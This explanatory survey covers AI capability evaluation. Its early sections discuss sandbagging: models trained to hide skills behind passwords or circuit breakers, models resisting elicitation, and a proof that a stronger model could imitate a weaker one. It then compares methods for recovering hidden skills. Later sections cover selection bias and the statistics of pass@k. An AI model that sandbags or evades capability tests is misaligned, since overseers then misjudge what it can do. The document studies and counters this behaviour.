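*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested several techniques on the multiple-choice versions of these models. The table gives accuracy without the password for a Mistral base model and its instruction-trained version. Guessing would score about 25%.

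| Technique | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the model's answer for it | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Random noise added to the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
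| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

The last row shows the method Niyigaba and colleagues propose. They look for attention heads (small components that move information between tokens) whose activity becomes less coordinated with that of related heads when the model hides its skill, then train adjustments to only those heads.

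No other technique worked on all four models. An evaluator who used only the two prompts would have concluded that the circuit-broken, instruction-trained model knew almost nothing. Fine-tuning did worse than prompting on both password-locked models, probably because it used only a few demonstrations. Its results also varied a lot between trials, with a standard deviation of 17 points in one case. A failed fine-tuning attempt is therefore weak evidence that a capability is missing, unless the evaluator also reports how much data the training used and how well the same training worked on a control.

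Later work has overturned part of the earlier conclusion about steering. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) set selected internal values to the levels they have when the model answers honestly. On eleven password-locked models, this method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores. On the models released with *The Elicitation Game*, it recovered 99% and 94% for the two Mistral versions but only 44% for a Gemma model. It failed on circuit-broken models.

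Le and colleagues also explain why weaker steering had failed. In a small model they examined closely, accuracy stayed low as they moved the internal value towards its honest level, then rose sharply once the value passed a threshold. So an evaluator who gradually tries harder and sees no improvement can't assume that more effort wouldn't help.

The method needs a few examples of the model answering honestly, and for the password-locked models these came from using the password. Niyigaba and colleagues point out that an evaluator who knows the password doesn't need elicitation, so they used partly successful prompts as a substitute for honest behaviour. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) likewise recovered hidden skills without changing the weights, but only where its theory of how the lock works predicted this was possible.

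### A test with evaluators who did not know the answer

In these experiments, the researchers knew that each model was hiding something. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave one team five models, two of which were sandbagging, and asked it to identify any that were. The team classified one of the five correctly using prompting, transcripts and measurements of the models' internal activity, but no training. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly labelled all three honest models as sandbagging. When the rules allowed training, it classified two correctly.

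Prompting misled the team because some prompts also improved the honest models. Training on a single correct demonstration worked much better. It restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, although the team ran out of time to try it on one of them and the researchers confirmed that result only after the game. Training on tasks where a model wasn't sandbagging was much less reliable.

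Even when training succeeded, the gain in score didn't precisely measure how much a model had been hiding. On one set of hacking exercises, the password raised a sandbagging model's score by 13 points, while training raised it by about 35. Training also raised an honest model's score on difficult science questions by 10 points. The team chose the stage of training with the highest score, which tends to exaggerate the gain.

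An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do may not need to know why its score was low, because the score after training is useful whether the model had been sandbagging or had just needed an example. But Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that sandbag for their own reasons, so success on these controls may overstate q₁ in the case that worries people most. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports that models trained to resist elicitation by reinforcement learning did so, though monitoring could detect them.

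### When elicitation gives an upper bound

Redwood Research asks under what conditions an elicited score is an upper bound on what a model will do after release, and distinguishes two uses of elicitation.

Repeated elicitation attempts can stand in for attempts by human users. If 100 full-time contractors can't get a model to do something dangerous, a lone attacker with less skill and less time probably can't either. This argument depends on how the contractors' skill and labour compare with the attacker's. The developer also has to repeat the test as better techniques become public.

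The other job is to rule out that the model itself will do better in real use than in the test. According to Redwood Research, fine-tuning does this under three conditions:

1. A model that would underperform on the test tasks would also underperform on the training tasks.
2. Underperforming leads to a worse result in training, such as a lower reward.
3. Training then removes the underperformance.

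The first condition can fail when there are few tasks. Suppose a developer trains the model on five dangerous tasks and tests it on five others. If the model underperforms on only one task and that task is in the test set, the training never corrects the underperformance. Training on other tasks was unreliable in the auditing game, which suggests that this is a practical problem.

The second condition fails if graders can't tell that the model could have done better. It can also fail if the model learns from human demonstrations that are worse than its own best work. Both problems get worse as models become more capable than the people who assess them.

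The third condition is most plausible in simple cases. Redwood Research argues that a rule such as "do not sandbag" is easy to learn, so a few examples may be enough to teach it, just as a few are enough to remove refusals. But good demonstrations are expensive, and training may not remove underperformance so rare that it barely affects the overall result. A safety margin can allow for a small remaining shortfall.

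Developers often just prompt a version of the model that they have trained not to refuse, which takes fewer resources. Redwood Research thinks this works against broad causes of underperformance, such as a general reluctance to do harm, because the training would have exposed and corrected them. The method is less convincing for a model that underperforms only on a few important tasks. Redwood Research considered models at the time too weak to underperform so selectively. That judgement needs regular checking, because Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that frontier models can already recognise some tests and adjust their performance to match a weaker system.

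### Models that do not cooperate

Some researchers doubt that evaluations can provide upper bounds on a model's capabilities at all. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations give only lower bounds, partly because elicitation is incomplete. Mahran (2026) goes further in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, claiming that no amount of behavioural testing can establish that an uncooperative model lacks an ability.

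An evaluator sees only a model's replies. A model that can tell apart every pair of inputs that a weaker model can has enough information to give the weaker model's reply every time. If it does so exactly, the two models produce the same results on every possible test, so harder questions, better scaffolds and more runs can't distinguish them.

A model that has an ability can still fail a test of it by not trying, but a model that can't tell two inputs apart must treat them the same way. If no reply is correct for both, it gets at least one wrong, so it can't pass as a stronger model on a test that includes both. A success can therefore establish that a model has an ability, but a failure can establish that it lacks one only if we assume it was trying.

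Mahran proves that a stronger model could in principle imitate a weaker one exactly, but doesn't show that any real model can. The stronger model would need to have enough information about the weaker one's behavior, and be able to compute its replies. Imperfect imitation leaves differences that a test might detect, and prompts did recover hidden skills from several of the locked models above. The proof also doesn't cover fine-tuning, which changes the model, or evidence that the model can't control, such as a system log.

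In Kaur's terms, exact imitation makes q₁ equal to q₀, so a null result leaves the odds unchanged. But an evaluator rarely knows for certain whether a model is cooperating, and can give the possibility a probability instead. Let h be the chance that a model with the skill would hide it successfully from the whole procedure. In the database example, the procedure found the skill in 90% of the models that had it. Allowing for concealment,

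q₁ = (1 − h) × 0.9.

If h is 5%, q₁ falls to 85.5%, and the chance that the model has the skill after a null result is 9% instead of 6%. If h is 50%, that chance is 27%. Even a procedure that never missed the skill in a cooperative model would leave a 3% chance if h is 5%, and a 25% chance if h is 50%. Repeating the same tests can't lower these figures, because a model that succeeded in hiding the skill the first time would presumably do so again. To lower them, the evaluator needs evidence about h, for example from fine-tuning the model or from records of its behaviour that the model can't alter.

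## Why the best of several scores overstates performance

An evaluator who suspects that a faulty scaffold is holding a model back has to try other configurations. But if they try many and report the highest score, that score will be too high on average, even if each individual score is unbiased.

Suppose the bug-fixing team tries 20 configurations, each of which fixes half of all bugs of this kind. If the team makes 100 independent runs of each, the highest score will be about 59% on average. The team will probably conclude that the winning prompt or scaffold improves the score by 9 points, but it should expect the same configuration to score 50% on 100 new bugs.

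### The expected maximum

Each score has a standard error of 5 points and roughly follows a bell curve. Measure each score's error in standard errors, and let Φ(x) be the chance that one such error is below x. The highest of M independent errors is below x only if all M of them are, so

P(highest error < x) = Φ(x)^M.

For M = 20, this equals one half when Φ(x) = 0.5^(1/20) = 0.966, which happens at x = 1.82. So in half of all such evaluations, the best score is more than 9.1 points too high. The average is slightly larger than this median because the highest error is occasionally very large:

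expected highest error = ∫ x d(Φ(x)^M),

which is 1.87 for M = 20. The expected best score is therefore 50 + 1.87 × 5, or 59.3%.

| Configurations tried, all truly at 50% | Expected highest error, in standard errors | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 52.8% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 55.8% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 57.7% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 59.3% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 61.2% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 66.2% |

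The error grows more slowly as configurations are added. Going from one configuration to ten adds 7.7 points, and going from ten to 20 adds 1.6. The error is also proportional to the standard error, so with 400 runs of each configuration instead of 100, the best of 20 would average 54.7%.

The same error occurs if a team runs one configuration on the whole benchmark several times and reports the best score. Averaging the scores avoids it. Pass@k also counts a task as solved if any of several runs succeeds, but it is explicitly a measure of what a user with k tries per task would get, whereas the best of 20 benchmark scores doesn't measure performance that a user could obtain.

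The table assumes that the errors are independent. But evaluators usually test every configuration on the same tasks, and if those tasks happen to be easy, all the scores rise together. Luck that affects every score equally doesn't affect which configuration scores highest. If this shared luck accounts for a fraction ρ of each score's variance, the expected error of the best of 20 scores is √(1 − ρ) × 1.87 standard errors. With ρ = 0.5, the team's best score would average 56.6%.

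In *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) measured how much shared tasks reduce this overstatement. They ran a small model in eight configurations, varying the randomness, the number of solved examples and whether the model reasoned step by step, and drew random samples from its results on MMLU-Pro. When all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, the highest score was on average 3.1 points above the true accuracy of the best configuration. When each configuration answered eight questions of its own, the excess was 18.9 points, because each score was based on fewer questions and luck with the questions no longer cancelled out between configurations.

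Viakhirev and colleagues also proved how large the error can get if the scores don't follow a bell curve. For M independent scores whose variances add up to V, it is at most

√((M − 1)/(2M)) × √V.

For the team's 20 configurations, V is 20 × 25 = 500, and the limit is 15.4 points.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value, such as an investment, should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if none of the estimates is biased. In their simplest example, three options have the same true value, and the highest estimate is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high.

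The disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, though more slowly than the paper originally reported. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) explains that a simulation error made the original figures too small. With true values one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations rather than the 0.22 first reported.

Suppose the team has three configurations that truly average 45%, 50% and 55%, again with a standard error of 5 points. The best one wins 73% of the time. On average, the winner's score overstates the winner's own true average by 0.54 standard errors, or 2.7 points. But it exceeds the true average of the best configuration by only 1.1 points, because the winner is sometimes one of the weaker two. (This smaller excess is 0.22 standard errors, the same as the figure that Smith and Winkler withdrew.)

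Selection therefore affects both terms of the earlier equation, bias = u − g. It adds 2.7 points to u, the amount by which the reported score exceeds the chosen configuration's true average. It also adds 1.6 points to g, the gap between the chosen configuration and the best one, because it sometimes picks the wrong configuration.

The gap is larger if C includes better configurations that the team never tried, so a best-of-20 score can still underestimate T. If a public scaffold that the team overlooked would reach 60%, the 59% from the opening example is very close to T, but only by accident. A customer who deploys the winning configuration will still get 50%.

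### Van Hasselt's theorems

Let μᵢ be the true average score of configuration i, and let μ* be the largest of these averages. In *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, Van Hasselt (2013) analysed the two usual ways to estimate μ*, which are to report the highest score or to choose a configuration on one set of data and score it on another.

If every score is unbiased, the highest score averages at least μ*. This is because the highest score is always at least as high as the truly best configuration's score, which averages μ*. The highest score averages exactly μ* only if the truly best configuration is certain to get it. If several configurations tie for truly best, each of them must be certain to get the highest score.

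If the evaluator chooses a configuration on one sample and scores it on an independent one, the result is never above μ* on average. To prove this, let wᵢ be the probability that configuration i wins on the first sample. The second sample is independent of the choice, so configuration i still averages μᵢ on it. The expected result is therefore

w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + … + w_Mμ_M ≤ μ*,

because the weights add up to 1 and a weighted average can't exceed its largest member. It is strictly below μ* if there is any chance of choosing a configuration that isn't the best.

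No estimator of the highest true average is unbiased for every possible set of true averages. Van Hasselt cites proofs for normal distributions and several other families. A short argument shows this for runs that either pass or fail. Suppose the team makes a fixed number of runs of two configurations with success rates p and q. The average of any estimate computed from the results is a polynomial in p and q, so it changes smoothly. The larger of p and q has a kink where p = q, so the average estimate can't equal it for every p and q.

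Either method can have the larger error. In one of van Hasselt's simulations, 1,000 online adverts each had a true click rate of 50%, and 100 visitors saw each advert. The highest observed click rate was more than 15 points too high on average, close to the prediction in the last row of the table. Choosing an advert on one part of the data and scoring it on another gave the right answer on average, because every advert had the same true rate.

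The result reversed when van Hasselt chose how complex a curve to fit to 81 noisy points. Reporting the best score gave an average error of +0.018, against a true value of −4.34. Cross-validation, which repeats the split so that each point is used for scoring, gave an average error of −0.190.

In *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing*, Waltz and Okhrin (2022) propose a compromise that averages the scores of all the options that aren't significantly worse than the highest-scoring one. Changing the significance level moves the estimate up or down, but the level that removes the bias depends on the true averages, which an evaluator doesn't know.

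### Errors in prompt search

Software for improving prompts repeats this selection many times. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the software kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of tasks. Hu and Tang then measured the final version's accuracy on 600 other tasks.

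With 16 tasks in the fixed set, the final score was 13 to 20 points too high, depending on the model and the type of task, compared with 1 to 5 points too high with 256 tasks. In one setting, where the model sorted bank customers' questions by topic, the score on the 16 tasks rose by 12.5 points, but accuracy on the other tasks fell slightly. This can happen because the software has many chances to keep a version that scored well by luck. In other runs, only 4% to 39% of the new versions after the first round were real improvements.

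The error can also exaggerate a real gain. Hu and Tang tested GEPA, a widely used prompt optimiser, using 16 tasks to choose among prompts. When the model sorted general questions by type, GEPA's own scores showed a gain of 38.8 points, but the true gain was 19.2. On the bank questions, its scores showed a gain of 18.8 points, but the true gain was 1.2. With 256 tasks, the reported and true gains differed by at most 3 points.

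Most benchmarks have more than 16 tasks, but some agent evaluations have 16 or fewer. FrontierMath had only 12 problems in the study by McFadyen and colleagues. Hu and Tang didn't test agents, but they expect the error to be larger if each configuration's results also vary from run to run.

An evaluator can simulate how large a gain luck alone would produce. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) does this by taking the task-by-task differences between two prompts, shifting them so that they average zero, and flipping their signs at random. The simulation keeps the best of k such results, where k is the number of candidates the optimiser checked, and repeats this 20,000 times. For an optimiser that checked 20 candidates on 50 mathematics problems, the median simulated gain was 6.2 points with no true improvement, and 5% of the simulated gains exceeded 9.8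 points. Luck alone could therefore explain an observed gain of 6 points from that optimiser.

With more tasks, the error is usually smaller but can still change a conclusion. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, searched for better prompts for 11 open-weight models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro. The best prompt's score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and search method. For law questions with random search, only 15 of 44 comparisons based on the best score correctly showed whether tuning had beaten the default prompt.

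These figures probably overstate the selection error. The reference value is a weighted average over all the prompts that the search kept, with only slightly more weight on the better ones. For two prompts that score 30% and 35%, the weights would be about 49% and 51%. Part of the excess is therefore the real advantage of using the best prompt instead of a typical one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison mixes this advantage with selection error.

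### Errors on leaderboards

A leaderboard can have the same problem if developers are allowed to test many models and publish only the best result. On Chatbot Arena, users vote between answers from two anonymous models, and the votes determine each model's rating. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test several versions privately and didn't have to publish all the ratings. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

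Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to show how much ratings can differ by luck alone. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points, so the 17-point difference is unsurprising. If those are 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would be rated about 21 points too high on average.

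Meta's 27 versions weren't identical, so the highest-rated one may also have been a better model. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of another model, which received 1,059 and 1,097, but one pair of ratings isn't enough to tell whether the difference came from quality or luck. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Still, the statistical objection holds regardless of the versions' quality. The researchers propose publishing every rating, including those of models the developer decides not to release.

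### Separate tasks for tuning and scoring

Van Hasselt's second result suggests the usual solution, which is to choose the configuration on some tasks and score it on others. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that choosing a prompt on the same tasks used to score it is enough to bias the score, even though the model is not trained on those tasks.

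The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends dividing the tasks into three sets that don't overlap:

| Set | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2 to 5 tasks | Trying things by hand and reading the model's answers |
| Tuning | 70% to 80% of tasks | Comparing prompts, settings and other choices |
| Evaluation | 20% to 30% of tasks | Producing the final score after tuning has ended |

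The Network calls the failure to separate tuning from final scoring "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation". Evaluators should not look at the evaluation set while tuning. The percentages are only a rule of thumb, because the number of tasks in the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more than their share of the total. With 10,000 tasks, for example, evaluators would not need to use 7,000 for tuning.

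The division also protects against the overfitting that the Network warns about. Rerunning the winning configuration on the same tasks would show whether it was just lucky in its runs. But if its prompt contains advice that happens to suit those particular bugs, which is overfitting, the score would stay high however many times it was rerun, and the problem would show up only on new bugs. Fresh runs on the old tasks are therefore enough to support a claim about those 100 bugs, but a claim about bugs in general needs new tasks.

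The Network also asks evaluators to record which settings they tried and discarded. The AI Security Institute has its researchers report negative results as well as positive ones, mainly to avoid duplicated work. A reader who learns from such records that 59% is the best of 20 scores can also estimate how much of it is luck.

### The price of a held-out score

The bug-fixing team could divide its 100 bugs into 3 for exploration, 72 for tuning and 25 for evaluation. A score of 50% on the 25 evaluation bugs would have a standard error of √(0.25/25), or 10 percentage points, twice as large as with all 100. The 95% interval would run from about 30% to 70%.

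The held-out score also tends to be below the best configuration's true average, because the team may choose the wrong configuration. The table compares the two methods for 20 configurations with independent errors. In the last column, one configuration has a true average of 60% and the other 19 have true averages of 50%.

| | All 20 average 50% | One averages 60%, the rest 50% |
|---|---|---|
| True average of the best configuration | 50.0% | 60.0% |
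| Expected highest score on all 100 tasks | 59.3% | 61.9% |
| Expected held-out score after choosing on 72 tasks | 50.0% | 54.5% |

In the last column, the tuning tasks identify the best configuration only about 45% of the time. The held-out score underestimates the best the model can do by 5.5 points on average, while the highest score overestimates it by only 1.9 points. For a dangerous capability, underestimating could be more harmful than overestimating.

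Even when all 20 configurations are equal, the held-out score isn't clearly more accurate than the highest score. The held-out score has a mean squared error of 100, all from variance, while the highest score's is about 94, nearly all from bias.

The held-out score has the advantage that its errors are easier to understand. It is an unbiased estimate of how the chosen configuration will perform on new tasks, and its standard error describes the remaining uncertainty. If it is used to estimate the best configuration's average, any bias is downward, so apart from noise it supports the claim that the model can do at least this well. The highest score supports neither claim, and its error depends on how many configurations the team tried, which readers often don't know.

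These advantages last only if the team uses the evaluation set once. If it scores five equally good finalists on the 25 tasks and reports the highest, the result is again too high, by up to 1.16 × 10, or nearly 12 points. The score also becomes inflated, though more slowly, if the team checks the held-out score, returns to tuning and checks again.

Cross-validation would let every task contribute to the final score, but the team would have to restart the tuning for each split. Software can do this, but a person who has read the model's failures on a bug can't forget them before tuning for the next split.

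An option that needs fewer evaluations is to hold out just enough tasks to check the reported gain. Hu and Tang scored the first and the latest instructions on 64 tasks that the software had never used for selection. This check took about a tenth as many evaluations as the search, removed the average bias, and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. But the remaining error was about as large as a typical gain, and they estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take several hundred tasks.

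Van Hasselt suggests calculating both the highest score and the held-out score. If they are close, both are more likely to be accurate. If they are far apart, the true maximum among the configurations tried often lies between them, but averaging them isn't a reliable way to find it, because sometimes almost all the error is in one of them.

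## Whether more attempts increase variance

Elicitation may not involve the trade-off between bias and variance found in machine learning, where a more flexible model fits its data more closely but changes more when the data change. If it did, extra attempts would lower the bias of a capability score but make it less stable, and an evaluator would at some point have to stop trying new configurations to keep the variance down.

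Variance here includes scatter from the choice of configurations to try. To isolate the effect of search, I first assume that the team can measure each configuration's true average exactly.

### Search without measurement noise

Let the true averages of all possible configurations be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The team tries M of them at random and reports the best, so the maximum T is 1. The M values divide the range into M + 1 gaps of equal average length, and the best value falls short of 1 by the length of the top gap. Hence

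bias = −1/(M + 1).

The best value is below x with probability x^M. Averaging the squared distance from 1 over this distribution gives

mean squared error = 2/((M + 1)(M + 2)),

and subtracting the squared bias leaves

variance = M/((M + 1)²(M + 2)).

Both bias and variance vanish as M grows. For the bug-fixing team, suppose the true averages are spread evenly between 40% and 60%.

| Configurations tried | Bias, in points | Standard deviation, in points | Mean squared error |
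|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | 5.8 | 133 |
| 4 | −4 | 3.3 | 27 |
| 9 | −2 | 1.8 | 7 |
| 19 | −1 | 1.0 | 2 |

Every extra configuration improves both columns, so there is no trade-off here. Without measurement noise, the mean squared error never rises, even if the true averages aren't evenly spread. Trying one more configuration can't lower the best average found so far, and that average can't exceed T, so its distance to T shrinks or stays the same. The variance can still rise for some distributions of the true averages.

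### The shape of the distribution

The table shows the variance of the best of M independent draws, relative to the variance of a single draw. For the exponential distribution, the chance of exceeding a value halves each time the value rises by a fixed amount. For the power law used here, the chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x³, so extreme values are much more common.

| Distribution of true averages | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | As M grows |
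|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread between two limits | 0.08 | 0.001 | Falls to 0 |
| Normal (bell curve) | 0.34 | 0.18 | Falls slowly to 0 |
| Exponential | 1.55 | 1.63 | Rises towards π²/6, about 1.64 |
| Power law | 5.2 | 24 | Grows without limit |

For a normal distribution, high values become rare so quickly that the best draws tend to be close together. *Some superconcentration inequalities for extrema of stationary Gaussian Processes* (2015) proves a bound on the fluctuations of the maximum that shrinks as the logarithm of M grows, if the draws are nearly independent. If the draws are correlated, the bound stops shrinking at a level set by the correlation. Even then, a result in *Chaos, concentration, and multiple valleys* (2008) shows that the variance of the maximum is at most of the order of the largest variance of any single draw.

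In the exponential case, the gap between the best and second-best draws has the same distribution as a single draw, however many draws there are, so the variance of the best draw is never lower than that of a single draw. Under the power law, the best draw in a larger set can be far better than any draw in a smaller one.

Success rates can't exceed 100%, so their variance must eventually fall as the search approaches the maximum, but it can rise first. Suppose 5% of the configurations the team might try have an average success rate of 70%, and the rest average 50%.

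| Configurations tried | Chance of finding a 70% configuration | Variance of the best | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 19 | 380 |
| 10 | 40% | 96 | 239 |
| 50 | 92% | 28 | 31 |
| 100 | 99% | 2 | 2 |

With one configuration, nearly every team would report 50%, so their results would agree but be wrong. With ten configurations, some teams find the better scaffold and others don't, which makes the variance five times as large. But the mean squared error is more than a third lower, so an evaluator who stopped at one configuration to keep the variance down would get a less accurate estimate on average.

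A measure without an upper limit, such as a time horizon in hours, may not stabilize in the same way. If the distribution has no maximum, bias relative to a maximum isn't finite, so the evaluator first has to limit the class of configurations.

Measurement noise affects the bias of the highest score more than its variance. In the earlier example of 20 equally good configurations, each score has a standard error of 5 points, but the highest score has a standard deviation of only 2.6. Two teams that both report their best of 20 will therefore tend to agree, but their agreement is not evidence that either score is right, because selection biases both upward by about 9 points.

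### Rare successes

Repeated runs of one configuration produce the same rise and fall in variance when success is rare. Suppose a model solves a task in 2% of independent runs, and the evaluator makes k runs and records a 1 if any succeeds and a 0 otherwise. This result has an average of pass@k and a standard deviation of

√(pass@k × (1 − pass@k)).

| Runs, k | pass@k | Standard deviation of one pass-or-fail result | Standard deviation of the pass@k estimate from 200 runs |
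|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.34 | 0.18 |

The pass-or-fail result varies most at about 34 runs, where pass@k is 50%. With one run, it is stable because the result is almost always "failed". If the evaluator wants to know whether the configuration can ever solve the task, the right answer is 1, and the mean squared error is the chance that all k runs fail. That chance falls from 98% with one run to 82% with 10 and 13% with 100, even though the variance rises between one run and 10.

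But if the evaluator wants to estimate pass@k itself, each result in the third column is already unbiased for its own k, and using more runs to increase k changes the quantity being estimated.

### The variance of a pass@k estimate

An evaluator who makes n runs, c of them successful, can improve on a single pass-or-fail result by using the unbiased formula from Chen and colleagues, 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k). The last column of the table applies it to 200 runs. The estimate is less precise for larger k because it then depends heavily on whether the 200 runs happened to contain two successes or six.

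If n is much larger than k, the variance for one task is approximately

k² p(1 − p)^(2k − 1)/n.

This approximation comes from the delta method, which uses the slope of a formula to work out how errors in its input affect its output. *MaP* (2025) uses the method to conclude that a pass@k estimate has drastically lower variance than a single pass-or-fail run, but this isn't always true. For the 2% task, the estimate of pass@100 from 200 runs has a standard deviation of 0.18, compared with 0.14 for a single run. The approximation gives 0.13 instead of 0.18 here because n is only twice k.

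*Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends at least two to four times as many runs as k. That may be enough for an average over many tasks, where independent errors partly cancel. For one task with a 2% success rate, the estimate of pass@100 has a standard deviation of about 0.11 even with 400 runs.

Putting the observed success rate straight into the pass@k formula gives an underestimate. Chen and colleagues found that some of this bias remained even with more than five times as many runs as k. They also found that the unbiased estimate can have slightly higher variance, so choosing between the two formulas involves a small trade-off between bias and variance. This trade-off comes from how the evaluator processes the runs, and both formulas become more accurate as runs are added.

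Chen and colleagues also found that making individual runs less predictable can help when a model gets many attempts. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. For one of their models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. The higher temperature made each run less likely to succeed, but it also made the programs more varied, which raised the chance that at least one of 100 runs would succeed.

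The unbiased formula doesn't work when k is larger than n. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that success rates p across tasks follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. It chooses the curve that makes the observed numbers of successes most likely, then averages 1 − (1 − p)^k over it. A task with no successes in ten runs can therefore still contribute to the predicted pass@1,000.

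Kazdan and colleagues tested the predictions against 10,000 actual runs per problem and found their method more accurate than earlier ones. One earlier method fitted a straight line to the logarithms of pass@k and k, but that relationship may not hold at small k. If the true success rates don't follow a beta distribution, Kazdan and colleagues' method will be biased, and more runs will not remove the bias. The method also assumes independent runs, so it doesn't cover an agent that learns from its earlier failures.

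### Three estimates of the expected best score

*Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest published example of a trade-off between bias and variance. Researchers often train a model many times with different settings and report the best result. Someone with less computing power may want to know what the best result would have been with fewer trials. An evaluator therefore uses B results to estimate the expected best result of n trials.

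Dodge and colleagues compared three estimators. Each averages the highest result across draws of n results from the set, but they differ in which draws they count. Suppose the set contains two results, 50% and 60%, and n is 2.

- The unbiased estimator doesn't allow repeats. The only possible draw contains both results, so the estimate is 60%.
- The second estimator allows repeats and counts different orders separately. Three of the four possible draws contain the 60%, so the estimate is 57.5%.
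- The third allows repeats but ignores order. Two of the three possible draws contain the 60%, so the estimate is 56.7%.

If the two results are independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points, the errors are as follows.

| Estimator | Bias, in points | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repeats | 0 | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| Repeats, order counts | −1.4 | 13.6 | 15.6 |
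| Repeats, order ignored | −1.9 | 13.0 | 16.5 |

Dodge and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 30 trials. The unbiased estimator had the highest variance, and the second estimator had the lowest mean squared error.

They also checked how often each estimator would pick the wrong model. They trained two text classifiers 100 times each, then repeatedly drew between 15 and 30 of each classifier's results and estimated the expected best score from that many trials. The unbiased estimator favoured the worse classifier more often. Because the number of trials equalled the number of results drawn, this estimator was the highest score in each draw, so the experiment is also evidence against comparing models by their best scores alone.

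However, the expected best of n can be well below the ceiling. In the simulation, scores averaged about 60% with a standard deviation of 7 points, and the highest possible score was 85.4%. The expected best of 30 trials is about 74%, so even a perfect estimate of it would be about 11 points below the ceiling, and the two biased estimators average lower still. They are useful for predicting what another team with the same budget would find, but not for estimating the best the model could do.

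The trade-off also arises after the trials have finished. It is a reason to choose one formula over another, but not to run fewer trials.

### Milestones and expert help

Two methods from 2024 had the opposite trade-off, reducing variance but underestimating the model. Phuong and colleagues proposed both for tasks so hard that an agent almost never completes them. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) then tested the methods in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*.

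The milestone method divides a task into steps, starts the agent at the beginning of each step as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiplies the success rates. Suppose a task has four steps, each with a 20% success rate, so the chance of completing all four is 0.16%. Forty full runs would most likely all fail, and the success rate estimated from them has a standard deviation of 0.63 percentage points. Ten runs of each step give an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.27 points.

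The method assumes that the agent must complete the steps in the planned order. If the agent also solves the task in 1% of runs by a route that skips a step, the true success rate is 1.16%, but the milestone estimate still averages 0.16%. Extra runs reduce the variance of the estimate but don't correct this bias.

Højmark and colleagues tested this on ten tasks, mostly from GAIA, with 100 full runs of each task and 100 runs of each milestone. When a full run counted as a success only if the agent completed every milestone in order, the true rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval for one task. It fell outside the interval for seven tasks when only the final answer mattered, and the method consistently underestimated success. They chose tasks with a natural sequence, so the error could be larger on work such as debugging, where the order is more flexible.

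In the second method, expert best-of-N, the model proposes several next actions and a human expert chooses one. The actions are ranked by the probability the model assigns them, and choosing the one in position i multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)). This factor is 1/2 even when the expert chooses the top-ranked action, so after ten such steps the estimate is 1 in 1,024, although the agent might have succeeded every time without help. In the experiments, the estimates were far too low and had little relation to the true rates.

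Højmark and colleagues recommended borrowing methods that engineers and physicists use for rare events. One method, importance sampling, changes the model to make the event common, then weights each occurrence by how much less likely it was under the original model. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies this method to rare failures of language models. It warns that the estimate's variance can become extremely large if the changed model misses some of the ways the event can happen.

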